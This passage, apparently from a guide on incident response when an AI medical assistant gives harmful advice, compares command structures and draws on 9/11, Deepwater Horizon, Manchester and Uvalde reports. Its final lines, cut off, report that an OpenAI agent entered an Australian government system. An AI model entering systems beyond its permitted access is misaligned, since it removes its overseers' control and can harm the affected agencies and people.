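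The companies have no equivalent of the official who coordinates the response to an oil spill. A regulator may eventually order the assistant off the market, but no official has a duty to join the first call and settle an argument between the hospital and the software firm. The responsible party is also easier to identify under spill law, since a leaking tanker has an owner. With the assistant, one company owns the model, another owns the product and a third wrote the leaflets.

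### Four structures for the three companies

Without a coordinator, the companies have four main options.

| Structure | How it would work for the hospital's incident | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate responses with liaison | Each company runs its own response and names a contact for the others | Can start at once, with no agreement | Engineers may change the prompt and the model on the same night without telling each other |
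| Lead organisation | One company sets the objectives and the others carry out their parts | Fast decisions | The leader may favour its own interests, and can't give orders to the others' staff unless they agree |
| Unified command | One representative from each company approves a joint plan | Each company has a say and keeps its own authority | The commanders may reach a deadlock |
| Neutral coordinator | An outside person or firm runs the meetings, the plan and the shared record | No stake in who was at fault | Controls none of the systems, and needs access to all three companies' information |

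Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance*, offer a theory of when three of these arrangements should work. They define a network as three or more independent organisations that pursue a common goal as well as their own. In the first form, shared governance, the members run the network together, as in a unified command. The second has a lead organisation. The third has a "network administrative organization", a separate body that exists only to run the network and can be as small as one person. A neutral coordinator would fill that role.

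They propose four conditions that determine which form is likely to be effective.

| Condition | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Separate administrator | The three companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Widespread | Low overall, centred on the leader | Moderate | The hospital and the model company may never have spoken |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many | Three, or many more if other hospitals join |
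| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high | High on protecting patients, low on who was at fault |
| Need for coordination and other shared skills | Low | Moderate | High | High, since a change by one company can undo another's work |

The number of members is the only factor that clearly favours unified command. Low trust and partial agreement favour a lead organisation, while the need for close coordination favours a separate administrator. If the companies agree on almost nothing, Provan and Kenis doubt that a network has much point, and each company would then run its own response.

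Their reasoning about trust also suggests which company could lead. A lead organisation needs little trust across the network because it works through one-to-one relationships. The software firm is the only one with a contract with both of the others. That makes it the natural hub for messages, but not necessarily the right company to set the objectives, because it may have the most to lose from an honest investigation.

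The number of members can change during an incident. Three companies form three pairs that must keep in touch. If the software firm's other 29 hospital customers join the response, there are 32 organisations and 496 pairs. Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than about six to eight organisations. A unified command that worked well for one hospital would therefore need to change once the fault is found to affect all thirty. The hospitals might choose one representative, or one hospital might stay in the command while the others work through a liaison officer.

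This theory is a useful guide, but the evidence for it is thin. *Modes of network governance revisited* (van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 184 empirical studies that cited the original paper. Only six considered all four conditions, and the reviewers call the evidence on what explains the different forms "small and primarily anecdotal". Support was strongest for the separate administrator, while one study partly contradicted the predictions about lead organisations. Most of the studies were case studies, and health and social care was the most common subject. Kenis helped write both the theory and the review, so the review is unlikely to be biased against the theory.

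The theory also concerns networks that have time to build trust and hire staff, whereas the patient's companies have one evening. A neutral coordinator needs a contract and confidentiality agreements in place before the incident, or it will spend the first day waiting for permission to read the logs. Who pays the coordinator may also affect how neutral the others believe it is.

### Five rules for choosing a leader

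If one company is going to lead, or have the final say in a unified command, the three companies need a rule for choosing it, and there are five plausible ones.

**The company closest to the harm could lead.** The hospital group knows who its patients are, can read their medical records and can bring them in for a scan, so it can do more for a single injured patient in the first hour than any other company. But suppose the software firm also sells the assistant to a dental practice with two dentists and a receptionist, and the assistant tells a patient with a spreading infection to wait until Monday. The practice is closest to him and should phone him, but it can't run a response through the night or judge whether a model rollback is safe.

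**Control of the cause.** If an AI agent is cancelling hundreds of surgical appointments because the software firm gave it the wrong permissions, the firm can see and correct the mistake, so it makes sense for the firm to direct the work while the hospital rebooks patients. This approach fails for the patient's clot, because on the first evening the cause could be the model, the prompt or the leaflet. A company could also avoid the lead by arguing that the fault lay elsewhere. Even a company that clearly controls the cause may prefer a narrow explanation, which is one reason the oil company doesn't have the final say over a spill.

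**Legal duty.** This rule works well when one company clearly has the duty and can act on it. If the assistant leaks patients' records, the hospital group, as the controller of the data, has to assess the risk to patients and may have to notify them. It would be odd for another company to direct that work. If the assistant gives harmful advice, several companies may have duties to different regulators, or none may have any. If only the model company had to report the clot, this rule would put it in charge of finding the hospital's patients.

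**Whoever detects the problem first leads.** This lets the response start at once, without a debate. The spill regulation uses a temporary version of this rule. If the first federal official to arrive is from one of the National Response Team's agencies, that official can begin the coordinator's normal work, in consultation with the coordinator, until the coordinator gets there. As a permanent rule it would work badly. If the model company's overnight tests found the fault first, the company would have to lead a response for patients it couldn't identify. A company that didn't want to lead would also have a reason not to look for problems.

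Leadership could go to the company with the widest view of other victims. A model company that finds the same dangerous answer in a hospital assistant, a pharmacy app and an insurer's helpline may be the only one that knows the three are connected. It is then in the best position to warn everyone and decide which customers to help first. But the company with the most customers doesn't always have the widest view. If the software firm has zero data retention, the model company can't search past replies. Even when logs exist, they show only who received the bad advice, not who followed it, so a hospital that checks its emergency admissions might find more of the injured patients.

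The rules often disagree, even about the same assistant. The table assumes that it is a medical device and compares three possible faults.

| Rule | The hospital's leaflet is out of date, and its nurse notices | The software firm's new prompt affects thirty hospitals, and a nurse at one notices | A model update affects many products, and the model company's tests find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harm | Hospital group | Thirty hospitals, with no single leader | Every affected business, with no single leader |
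| Control of the cause | Hospital group | Software firm | Model company |
| Legal duty | Software firm | Software firm | Software firm, and possibly the model company |
| First to detect | Hospital group | The nurse's hospital | Model company |
| Widest view of other victims | Software firm | Software firm | Model company |

A nurse can't tell the first two cases apart from the reply on her screen. She knows only that she has noticed a risk to a patient at her hospital. Any rule that assigns leadership by the cause or the number of victims therefore needs an interim leader while the companies establish those facts, and a way to transfer command afterwards.

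### Research on whether incident command works

People who teach incident command favour it, but research on its results is limited and mixed. The most favourable evidence comes from a study of one fire department, which found that a very bureaucratic system, with formal roles and a strict hierarchy, could produce flexible and reliable organisations in volatile conditions. That is encouraging, but firefighters in one department train together and share an employer, unlike responders from three separate companies.

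In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre studied nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search and rescue teams. They found that the Incident Command System could help in a range of emergencies, but called it only a partial solution. How well it worked depended on the context, which they thought earlier writers had largely neglected. These disasters were large enough to need federal rescue teams, so the results may have little bearing on an incident that a hospital manager handles by phone.

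Donald Moynihan's research (2009) is closer to the companies' problem. Nowell et al. (2017) report that he found authority was often shared in practice, despite the system's emphasis on a single commander. Trust and earlier working relationships were important to how well the organisations cooperated. Coordination became harder as the number and variety of organisations grew, and newcomers were often hard to absorb into the system. In an AI incident, the model company might well be a newcomer, joining the response on the second day with engineers nobody at the hospital has met.

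Nowell et al. asked 25 of the most experienced incident commanders in the United States about the relationships that an effective wildfire response needs, and combined their answers into a model of an ideal network. The network had a closely connected core and a looser outer ring, rather than a rigid hierarchy or a group in which everyone talked to everyone. In the hospital's case, the three companies' commanders and the nurses' supervisor might talk frequently, with the cloud platform and other hospitals joining when needed.

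The study reports the beliefs of expert commanders who have spent their careers using this system. It didn't measure whether fires did less damage when responders had such a network. Nowell et al. explain that this would be difficult to measure because so many other things affect the outcome of a disaster that researchers would need a very large number of cases to isolate the effect of the network's structure.

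Other work has not settled the argument either. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that revisions simplified the system and allowed critical management functions to weaken. *The Efficacy of Incident Management Teams and Emergent Multi-Organizational Networks* (Bailey, 2016) describes a debate about both the system and how inconsistently people apply it. Inconsistent use makes the system hard to evaluate, because its supporters can blame any failure on responders who didn't follow it properly. A dissertation by Williams (2023) found that opinions still varied greatly among scholars and practitioners.

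The evidence therefore reasonably supports individual practices, such as clear roles and a shared plan, but there is little proof that incident command as a whole produces better results than the alternatives. The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from physical emergencies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is a more relevant case because its main work in a crisis is to find out what is happening and advise others. *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*, published by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, describes how the agency adapted incident command to this work. Investigating a language model is also largely a search for knowledge, so AI companies should expect to adapt the system too.

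### Where the comparison with emergency services breaks down

Liability is the obvious difference between three companies and three fire departments. The software firm's lawyers may want the plan to say that the model failed, while the model company's lawyers may prefer "prompt error". A written plan could become evidence if the patient sues. Companies with opposed interests can still use unified command. The National Response Team lists business survival, public image and the prospect of criminal prosecution among the priorities that spill responders may have, and it advises commanders to discuss their constraints openly at the first meeting. The companies could at least agree to write "cause unknown" in the plan until they have test results, and to leave arguments about fault to people who are not running the response.

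The lack of a common superior is more serious. In Terwilliger's example of a car accident on a city's main street, the police and fire departments both answer to the city manager. The hospital, the software firm and the model company have no such person above them. Many disaster responses have the same problem. Nowell et al. point out that no US body can force all the public, private and voluntary groups in a complex disaster to cooperate, yet they often do. But the public agencies among them have a legal mandate to protect people, while a model company's engineers have other customers waiting. The companies would need a contract specifying who decides particular questions when the commanders disagree, and how quickly.

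Emergency services also learn a shared system before they need it. Federal law requires the US Department of the Interior to use the national incident management system, and the department's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) sets minimum training for staff who may respond to incidents. Since 2005, federal agencies have also had to require adoption of the system as a condition of preparedness funding, as far as the law allows. No equivalent rule covers the three companies. Each may already have an "incident commander", but with different powers.

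A large hospital group could make training a condition of purchase, much as the government made it a condition of funding, and practise with the software firm once or twice a year. The model company is harder to include. If it had 5,000 business customers, spending one working day on an exercise with each would take about 20 years. A standard drill that many customers could join would be more realistic, with separate exercises for those whose products could seriously injure someone.

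Unified command also relies on each organisation being able to commit its own resources to the incident. A fire department can send three engines and keep the rest at home, and the software firm can change the assistant for its hospital customers. But if the model company withdraws a faulty update to protect the hospital's patients, a bank in another country that is not part of the command may lose a fix it needs.

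## What after-action reports found when agencies failed to work together

Fire and police departments in the same city both protect the public and usually answer to the same mayor, yet they can fail to work together even when a written plan specifies who leads. After the worst failures, governments publish official reports on who knew what and when. Four of these reports cover the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017 and the Uvalde school shooting in 2022. The response at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 went mostly well, so it is a useful check on the others.

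### New York, 11 September 2001

In July 2001, New York City Mayor Rudolph Giuliani updated a directive that named one agency as "Incident Commander" for each type of emergency. The Mayor's Office of Emergency Management would coordinate the agencies at the scene and pick the commander if no agency was the obvious choice. But according to *Heroism and Horror*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, the fire and police departments each still considered itself autonomous that September, and they weren't ready to coordinate fully in a major incident.

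When the first plane hit the North Tower at 8:46 a.m., the agencies understood that the fire department was in charge. Firefighters would get people down from the upper floors, and police officers would then get them away from the complex. But the fire department never managed the city's whole response, although the directive required it to. The fire chiefs worked from the tower lobbies and a command post on West Street, while the police directed their rescue teams from the corner of Church and Vesey streets. Those who first received important information often did not pass it on.

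| Time | What someone knew or decided | What happened to that information |
|---|---|---|
| 8:57 | Fire chiefs had ordered the evacuation of both towers | Nobody told the emergency call operators, who often advised callers to stay put for the next hour |
| 8:58 | A police helicopter pilot reported that he couldn't land on the North Tower's roof | Nobody told the call operators, although some callers talked of climbing to the roof |
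| 9:37 | A caller in the South Tower said that a floor in the 90s was collapsing | An operator and a dispatcher garbled the message, and 15 minutes later police at the scene heard that the 106th floor was crumbling |
| 9:51 | A police helicopter crew warned that large pieces of the South Tower might fall | The fire department's van that could pick up the helicopters' channel was in a garage for repairs |
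| 9:59 | A fire department boat reported that the South Tower had collapsed | Apparently nobody at the scene heard, because the collapse had driven the fire chiefs from every command post |

The emergency calls are the part of this account most like an AI incident. The fire chiefs made the right decision within about ten minutes, but the people talking to the public kept giving the old advice. A group of Port Authority employees on the 64th floor of the North Tower could have walked out. Police desks in two cities gave them conflicting advice about whether to leave, so they waited, and most of them died when the tower fell. Similarly, a hospital group, the software firm and the model company might agree at 9 p.m. that the assistant's advice about swollen legs is unsafe. If nobody tells the nurses on the hospital's night phone line, a patient who calls to check may hear that the assistant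 is usually right.

At about 9:15 on the morning of September 11, 2001, a police rescue team tried to check in with the fire chiefs in the lobby of the World Trade Center's North Tower. The chiefs rebuffed the team, and staff from the Office of Emergency Management didn't step in. Shortly afterwards, another police team entered the South Tower, where an official from the same office made sure that it checked in, and the team agreed to support the firefighters. The departments and the directive were the same in both towers, but the office intervened only in the South Tower. Two encounters can't prove much, but they support having a neutral coordinator who is willing to intervene.

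The 9/11 attack on the World Trade Center killed 343 firefighters, 37 Port Authority police officers and 23 city police officers. The 9/11 Commission found that the fire department had sent no more than 32 companies to the North Tower, and that at least 24 of them received the order to leave. The deaths therefore can't be blamed simply on the departments' failure to talk to each other, or on the firefighters' radios, which worked badly in tall buildings. Many members of the companies that received the order died because they stopped to help people, waited to regroup or didn't realise how urgent it was. Most of the fire department's evacuation orders didn't include the news that the other tower had collapsed. The police commander's order did, and he repeated it when one team asked him to because they found the news so hard to believe.

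The police helicopters would have helped less than many people think. No police pilot predicted either tower's collapse before the South Tower fell, and the crew of the fire department's own boat reported that collapse as soon as the police did. Sharing a command post with the police wouldn't have fixed the fire department's internal communications. The Commission concluded that a unified system works only if each participant can control and communicate with its own units. Similarly, a joint command can't do much for a hospital group that can't reach its own night staff.

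The Commission judged that there were too many variables to quantify the effects of poor coordination between the fire and police departments. It was sure that poor coordination hadn't harmed the evacuation of civilians, but it thought the failure to inform the call operators might have hurt people on the South Tower's upper floors, where one staircase was passable at first. These two findings are consistent only if "coordination" means coordination between the departments' units at the scene, which leaves out the operators that callers depended on.

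### The Pentagon on the same morning

Hijackers flew a plane into the Pentagon at 9:37. Within four minutes, the Arlington County Fire Department had set up a command post with a clear view of the crash site. At 9:55 the incident commander ordered everyone out of the impact area because part of the building was about to fall. It fell at 9:57 and injured no responders.

Other organisations also had strong claims to lead. The Pentagon was the headquarters of the US military. Because this was a terrorist attack, the Justice Department was the lead federal agency, and it had delegated the operational work to the FBI. The fire department took command because the urgent problems were a fire, a damaged building and people who needed rescue. Arlington led the rescue and recovery for ten days, and the FBI took command of the crime scene on 21 September, according to Firehouse's *Analysis of 9/11 Pentagon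 Response Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses* (2002). Command therefore depended on the work that needed doing, so nobody had to decide on the first morning which agency mattered most.

When Arlington's fire chief, Ed Plaugher, arrived, he left Chief James Schwartz in command and handled the press and other outside demands himself, according to Fire Engineering. A chief executive who joins the companies' incident call could do the same.

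The Commission said the response succeeded because the responders knew and trusted each other, used the Incident Command System, and planned as a region. Many of the agencies had trained together and were already preparing for the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, due in Washington later that month. Schwartz later made the point about trust more bluntly in an interview in Carlee's *First Responder Commanders Reflect 10 Years Later*: "you can only command people who give you the permission to command." He was talking about public agencies that had rehearsed together, but the point is even more true of a hospital manager who needs something from a model company's engineers.

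The Pentagon responders had many of the same practical problems as those in New York. Radio channels were overloaded, mobile phones were little use, and some units turned up without being asked. For the first few hours, messengers on foot were at times the most reliable way to communicate, according to the Herald-Standard's *Report lauds response to Pentagon calls for better communication*. Poor equipment alone therefore doesn't explain why the New York response went worse. But the Pentagon was also a much easier job, because there was one site, it was simple to secure, and the fire wasn't 1,000 feet above the ground. The Commission called the two experiences "not comparable", though it drew broader lessons from the Pentagon. The contrast makes trust and practice plausible explanations, but it can't show how much difference they made.

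### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 men, and oil from BP's well flowed into the Gulf of Mexico until 15 July. Under US spill law, a federal coordinator directed the clean-up, and BP was part of the command as the responsible party. The Coast Guard opened command posts in Houma, Louisiana, and Mobile, Alabama, with a unified area command above them. About ten days after the explosion, Admiral Thad Allen became National Incident Commander, a new position above the unified area command.

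The U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011) describes confusion at every level of government about whether the Secretary of Homeland Security or Admiral Thad Allen, the National Incident Commander, was running the response. The Secretary had overall responsibility for coordinating federal resources, and White House officials, cabinet secretaries and BP executives were also involved or appearing in the media. The confusion eased once Allen became the public face of the government's effort. Legal authority doesn't seem to be enough if the people who have to cooperate don't know who has it.

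Local officials had the most trouble. They were used to the system for hurricanes, in which local government leads and the state and federal governments support it. Few of them had heard of the oil-spill system, which works from the top down. The planning committee for the New Orleans area was meant to meet every year but had met only seven times in ten years, and there is no record of any local government attending. State and federal officials believed that someone had invited the local officials, who told the reviewers that nobody ever had. Three companies could easily repeat this if the software firm assumes that its account manager has told the model company about the joint plan.

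Louisiana then set up a second response. The governor declared a state of emergency, and the state's emergency centre began making decisions independently of the unified command. BP, the responsible company and a member of that command, gave the state and its parishes (Louisiana's counties) millions of dollars for separate operations that rivalled the command's. Officials in Washington told the area command to "do whatever it takes to make the Parishes happy." The White House held daily calls with governors and local leaders, and some of the orders from those calls led to tactics that proved wrong or ineffective.

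A hospital group's chief executive could cause the same problem by phoning the model company's chief executive and agreeing on a fix that the incident commander hears about an hour later. Even if the fix is a good idea, engineers who are halfway through testing another change won't know which change worked.

BP and the government worked less closely as public anger grew. At first BP's commander shared a room with the government's commanders, but later they moved into separate rooms and met only for briefings. A directive stopped the Coast Guard from appearing at press events with BP, and officials dropped BP from the national calls. The reviewers thought these changes weakened the joint effort. They also noted that press coverage had left opposite impressions, that the Coast Guard and BP were fighting and that they were colluding. The reviewers saw the two working together effectively and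 found no evidence of collusion.

The size of the command also affected how well it worked. In Mobile, two federal agencies besides the Coast Guard were full members of the command and had to sign its decisions, while in Houma the same agencies only gave advice. The reviewers concluded that full membership had slowed decisions in Mobile and confused the agencies' own staff, and that advisers could have provided the same benefits. This is a good argument for giving only an advisory role to a cloud platform that just hosts the model, unless the response needs the platform to switch something off.

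Local teams also waited 24 to 48 hours for answers from the command posts, until commanders let local branches make operational decisions themselves. The daily action plans commonly ran to more than 100 pages and often reached crews too late to help them plan their day. Staff who should have been supporting those crews spent their time answering requests for information from Washington. Allen had meant to keep his organisation small, but it grew to 138 people, largely to handle these requests.

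Nobody has quantified the harm the confusion caused. The reviewers' most concrete example concerns dispersants, the chemicals that break up oil. The Environmental Protection Agency intervened over their toxicity and the volume in use, and responders stopped using them for a time, which may have let more oil reach the coast. The agency's concerns were legitimate, but the reviewers said it should have foreseen and studied them years earlier. Similarly, a model company that doubts the safety of going back to an older version should raise those doubts before a hospital needs it.

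Still, many of the people interviewed said that unified command had worked as intended, and the reviewers agreed that it had mostly worked well. According to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), the staff of the National Commission, which President Obama set up to investigate the spill, found that industry and government were completely unprepared for a major blowout but that the response after it was impressive. Government scientists with little background in deep-sea drilling quickly established meaningful oversight of the work on the well. That is encouraging for a hospital group that doubts whether it can question a model company's tests. It needs access to the results and a few people who can interpret them, but it doesn't need to know how to train a model.

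### Manchester, 2017, and Uvalde, 2022

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at the Manchester Arena. The emergency services already had a method for working together, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP), which came out of the inquest into the London bombings of 7 July 2005. Under JESIP, police, fire and ambulance commanders were supposed to meet in one place or, if they couldn't, to communicate effectively. They did neither, according to IFSEC Global's report on the findings of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022).

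The police were responsible for coordinating the response to the Manchester bombing. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry, found that they had failed to establish proper command and control from the outset, according to Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*. The police declared Operation Plato, the code for a suspected roaming terrorist attack, but didn't tell the fire or ambulance services, according to BTW Media. Commanders also failed to agree quickly on a place to meet. Security Middle East Magazine's *Manchester Bombing Inquiry* reports that the fire service sent engines to a station three miles away to wait for more information.

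Firefighters reached Manchester Arena two hours after the explosion, and only one paramedic entered the scene in the first 40 minutes, according to IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*. The inquiry found that one of the 22 people killed, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with better care, but that many of the injuries were beyond treatment. It examined each victim's injuries individually, so it could reach a much firmer conclusion than the 9/11 Commission could.

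Saunders praised the heroism of many people that night. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public saved lives in a place that might still have been dangerous. The firefighters were waiting at the wrong place for information that another service had, and the command findings don't suggest that they were unwilling to go in. According to Professional Security, Saunders didn't think any of the commanders had meant to make a wrong decision, and he said some had lacked sufficient instruction or training.

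When a gunman attacked Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, on 24 May 2022, the police chief who was supposed to lead the response didn't take charge. The gunman killed 19 children and two teachers and injured at least 17 other people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Critical Incident Review* (2024). The school district's plan for such an attack gave command to its police chief, who was among the first officers to arrive but later said that he hadn't considered himself the incident commander. Hundreds of officers came from other agencies, many of them senior to him, but none clearly took over. Officers waited 77 minutes after the first arrivals before they confronted and killed the gunman, while wounded children and teachers lay in the classrooms.

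Even with better equipment, responders wouldn't have known who was in charge. The same confusion can arise in an ordinary AI incident. For example, a contract makes the hospital group's IT manager the "designated incident lead", but he thinks of the bad reply as the software firm's incident. The other people on the call assume he is in charge because of the contract, while he assumes the firm's engineers are because they are doing most of the talking.

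### The same failures between AI companies

Five failures come up in these reports, though none of the disasters had them all to the same degree.

| Failure | Where it happened | The same failure between AI companies | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one declared command | Uvalde; Manchester, where the police failed to establish it | Three companies join a call, each assumes that another is in charge, and the assistant stays on | Police have a duty to act; a company may stay silent because taking charge could look like admitting fault |
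| Separate command posts | New York; Deepwater Horizon, after the commanders changed rooms | Each company works in its own chat channel, and the software firm changes the prompt while the model company tests the old one | Companies can join one call in seconds, but their lawyers may want separate channels |
| Information held by one agency | New York's helicopters; Manchester's Operation Plato | The model company confirms a fault, and the hospital hears two days later | The emergency services mostly forgot to pass things on; a contract may forbid a company from doing so |
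| Plans never rehearsed together | Deepwater Horizon's local governments; New York's fire and police departments, at the scale they needed | The plan names a contact at the model company whom nobody has ever phoned | Neighbouring agencies can train together every year; a model company has thousands of customers |
| Public distrust of the responsible company | Deepwater Horizon | After bad press, the hospital drops the model company from its calls and loses the engineers who can test the model | Everyone knew whose well was leaking; with the assistant, the hospital's own leaflet may be at fault |

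The second and third failures are easy to confuse, but fixing one doesn't always fix the other. New York's fire department couldn't get the news of the South Tower's collapse to its chiefs, even though the news was on the department's own radio channel. Similarly, putting three companies in one chat channel won't help much if the message about the faulty version is one of 400 that evening and nobody is assigned to read them.

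AI incidents also differ from all these disasters in having no physical scene. Everyone in Lower Manhattan could see that something terrible had happened, whereas dangerous replies from an AI product appear on individual patients' phones in different cities. Emergency services met because they went to the same place, but the companies responding to an AI incident have to arrange to talk to each other.

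On the other hand, the companies can usually stop the source of the harm much more easily. Fire chiefs in New York knew within minutes that they couldn't put the fire out, and BP took almost three months to stop the oil. The software firm can switch off questions about symptoms in a few minutes once somebody decides to. If patients at its thirty hospitals ask a total of 40 such questions an hour, a delay as long as the Manchester fire service's would expose another 80 patients to the fault. Most of those 80 would probably come to no harm, but the companies couldn't blame the delay on smoke, distance or danger, because they lacked only a person with the authority to approve the shutdown.

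These cases offer less guidance on distrust than on the other failures, because only one involved a private company that the public held responsible. In that case, the government could distance itself from BP because it had its own authority, ships and scientists. A hospital group has nothing comparable. It can refuse to appear in public with the model company, but keeping the company's engineers out of the working calls would be unwise, because they may be the only people who can run the tests.

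### How much weight these reports can bear

After-action reports on disasters don't show how often the same weaknesses do no damage. The Coast Guard's reviewers noted that the US spill system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 incidents a year since 1990. Some of those responses must have had separate command posts or a confused first hour, but nobody wrote a long report on them because the oil was cleaned up. If poor coordination is also common in successful responses, the reports make it look more dangerous than it is. The Pentagon response offers a limited comparison, because its responders had trouble with communications and uninvited units but not with command, though it is only one case and they were unusually well prepared.

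The 9/11 Commission acknowledged that it was judging decisions with hindsight. The most painful example is the South Tower, where an announcement told people to stay in or return to their offices before the second plane hit. The Commission found the advice to stay understandable, because nobody expected another plane and moving thousands of people seemed dangerous. It was more critical of guards who sent people back upstairs from the lobby. Thomas Von Essen, New York's fire commissioner at the time, rejected the criticism from the Commission's staff. He replied that the attack was nothing like a training exercise and that "everything worked sometimes", according to CBS News. This is a reasonable defence of individual decisions, but a weaker one of departments that had had a directive since July and hadn't learned to use it.

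The same caution applies to AI incidents. Once the companies know that a model update caused the bad replies, a rollback at 8 p.m. will look obviously right, even if at the time it might have looked like a gamble that would bring back a fault the update had fixed.

Some reviewers were close to the organisations they reviewed. The Coast Guard commissioned the Deepwater Horizon review of its own preparedness, although the team included officials from other agencies and states, with advisers from the oil industry and conservation groups. The team kept no verbatim transcripts of its interviews, and where accounts conflicted, it used its best judgment without trying to decide who was credible. The review was nonetheless very critical of the Coast Guard, which is a reason to trust it more. The Coast Guard let staff from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore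 Drilling take part in the review's interviews, and the Commission called this invaluable. Where the two reports agree, they may be relying on the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

The Uvalde reviewers had more evidence. Police Chief Magazine's *Tactical Decision-Making* reports that they examined more than 14,100 pieces of data and documentation, held more than 260 interviews and spent 54 days on site. Evidence on that scale can show very precisely what happened, but it can't show as well what would have happened under a different commander, which is what anyone choosing a command structure wants to know.

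These reports repeat one another a great deal. *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006) examined the lessons that responders draw from disasters and found that identifying them is fairly easy but learning them is much harder, because lessons tend to be "isolated and perishable". One of its examples is the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, where, according to the official report it quotes, the incident command post had three different locations within the first few hours. Six years later, New York's departments were again working from separate posts.

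The Coast Guard's reviewers found that their service had not acted on some of the lessons from earlier spills. A report on a 1996 spill in San Francisco Bay had made 35 recommendations, and the reviewers identified six that might have helped in 2010 if the Coast Guard had carried them out, including one to involve local organisations in planning and exercises. A review of another spill there in 2007 made 190 recommendations, and many of the problems it described recurred in the Gulf. ASIS International's *Manchester Inquiry* reports that many of the failures in Manchester had also appeared in earlier exercises or real emergencies.

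The same recommendations may recur because they were right but the agencies ran out of money or interest. The reviewers favoured this explanation, and noted that political attention fades quickly after a big spill. Another possible explanation is that advice such as "communicate better" is too vague to follow, or requires more than busy organisations can sustain, and each new report repeats it without making it more practical. The reports don't show which explanation is right, because the people who write them seldom return to check whether a recommendation worked where it was adopted.

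The Coast Guard's report on a 2002 national exercise had already proposed a remedy: after recording a lesson, someone had to change the plan and then test the new plan in a later exercise to see whether it fixed the problem. If the three companies wrote "improve escalation to the model provider" after the patient's clot, they would then have to change their escalation plan and test it. Three months later, someone at the hospital would send the software firm a made-up dangerous reply at 9 p.m. and time how long an engineer at the model company took to answer the phone.

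## Giving notice and opening a joint response

That drill tests a single phone call. In a real incident, the caller has several other tasks in the first hour, and some of them protect patients sooner than the call does.

Suppose an emergency doctor phones the hospital group at 8:10 p.m. and reaches the night manager. The doctor is treating the knee patient for a blood clot and has just read the assistant's advice on the patient's phone.

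| Time | Step | What the night manager does |
|---|---|---|
| 8:10 | Recognise the harm | Treats bad advice and an injured patient as an incident, without waiting for proof that one caused the other |
| 8:12 | Set a provisional severity | Picks the highest level, because the assistant is still answering other patients |
| 8:15 | Stop what the hospital can stop | Switches off questions about symptoms and sends those messages to a nurse |
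| 8:20 | Reach named contacts | Phones the software firm's on-call engineer, who phones the model company's |
| 8:35 | Open one call | Brings all three companies onto the same line |
| 8:40 | Declare who leads | Gives her name, says she is in command and asks each company to confirm it aloud |
| From 8:10 | Record times and facts | Keeps a log, and hands it to someone else as soon as there is someone to take it |

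The night manager should use the local switch before making the phone calls, because it takes a minute and needs nobody's permission. Before using it, the manager should ask the doctor to photograph the exchange, since the photograph may be the only copy. If the hospital has no switch of its own, the manager should call the software firm earlier, at 8:12.

The person who opened the call takes command and can hand over later. It helps to say this aloud, even if it may feel theatrical with four people on the line, because a written plan may not settle who is in charge. The officers at the Uvalde school shooting had a written plan that named a commander, but he didn't think it meant him. Each company can keep a private line to its lawyers, as long as nobody changes the assistant or the model without telling everyone on the joint call.

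The log needs to separate what people saw from what they suspect. An entry like "8:31, engineer says the prompt changed last Tuesday" is useful, but "8:31, prompt caused it" could lead everyone to investigate the wrong cause for hours. A court may also read that entry two years later.

### What a first notice contains

The phone call should be followed within minutes by a written notice, so that the engineer who comes on shift at midnight reads the same facts. The night manager might write:

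> This is a provisional Level 1 incident. Yesterday at 18:52 UTC our patient assistant told a woman with a swollen calf to rest her leg. She is now in hospital with a blood clot. We learned of this at 20:10 UTC today. We don't know the cause, or whether other patients have had similar advice. We have switched off symptom questions at our own hospitals. Please save all logs for account 4471 from the past seven days, check your other customers, and join the call below by 20:35. Helen Marsh, night manager, is in command and will answer this number. We will send the next update at 21:30.

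It takes about three minutes to write, and each part has a use.

| Minimum content | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| What happened, and how badly someone is hurt | The recipient leaves it until morning |
| When it happened and when the sender found out, with a time zone | Engineers search the wrong hours of the logs |
| The product and account, and the model version if the sender knows it | The model company can't find the exchange among thousands of customers' requests |
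| What the sender doesn't know | The recipient assumes that only one patient is at risk |
| What the sender has already changed | Two companies change the same thing, or test a version that is no longer running |
| What the recipient should do, and by when | The recipient reads it as news and files it |
| Who is in command, a phone number and the time of the next update | Replies go to an inbox that nobody is watching |

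The patient's name isn't on the list, because the engineers can find the exchange without it. A sentence saying that the notice admits no fault may help the sender's lawyers approve it quickly, but it is better to agree on that wording in the contract than to negotiate it during the incident.

The cause isn't on the list either. The software firm can switch off symptom questions and save its logs without knowing whether the fault lies in the model, the prompt or the leaflet. Finding the cause will also probably take evidence from all three companies, so a company that tries to find it before contacting the others may not be able to.

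A company has reason to give notice before it finishes checking, because another company may delete logs in the meantime that can't be recovered. There are also reasonable arguments for waiting. An early notice may trigger a legal deadline for the company that receives it. It may also be wrong, and a mistaken alarm at thirty hospitals would waste a night of nurses' work. But the sender can correct a mistaken notice an hour later.

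### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In 2026, OpenAI chose to wait for more facts before telling the Australian government that one of its AI agents had entered a government system.

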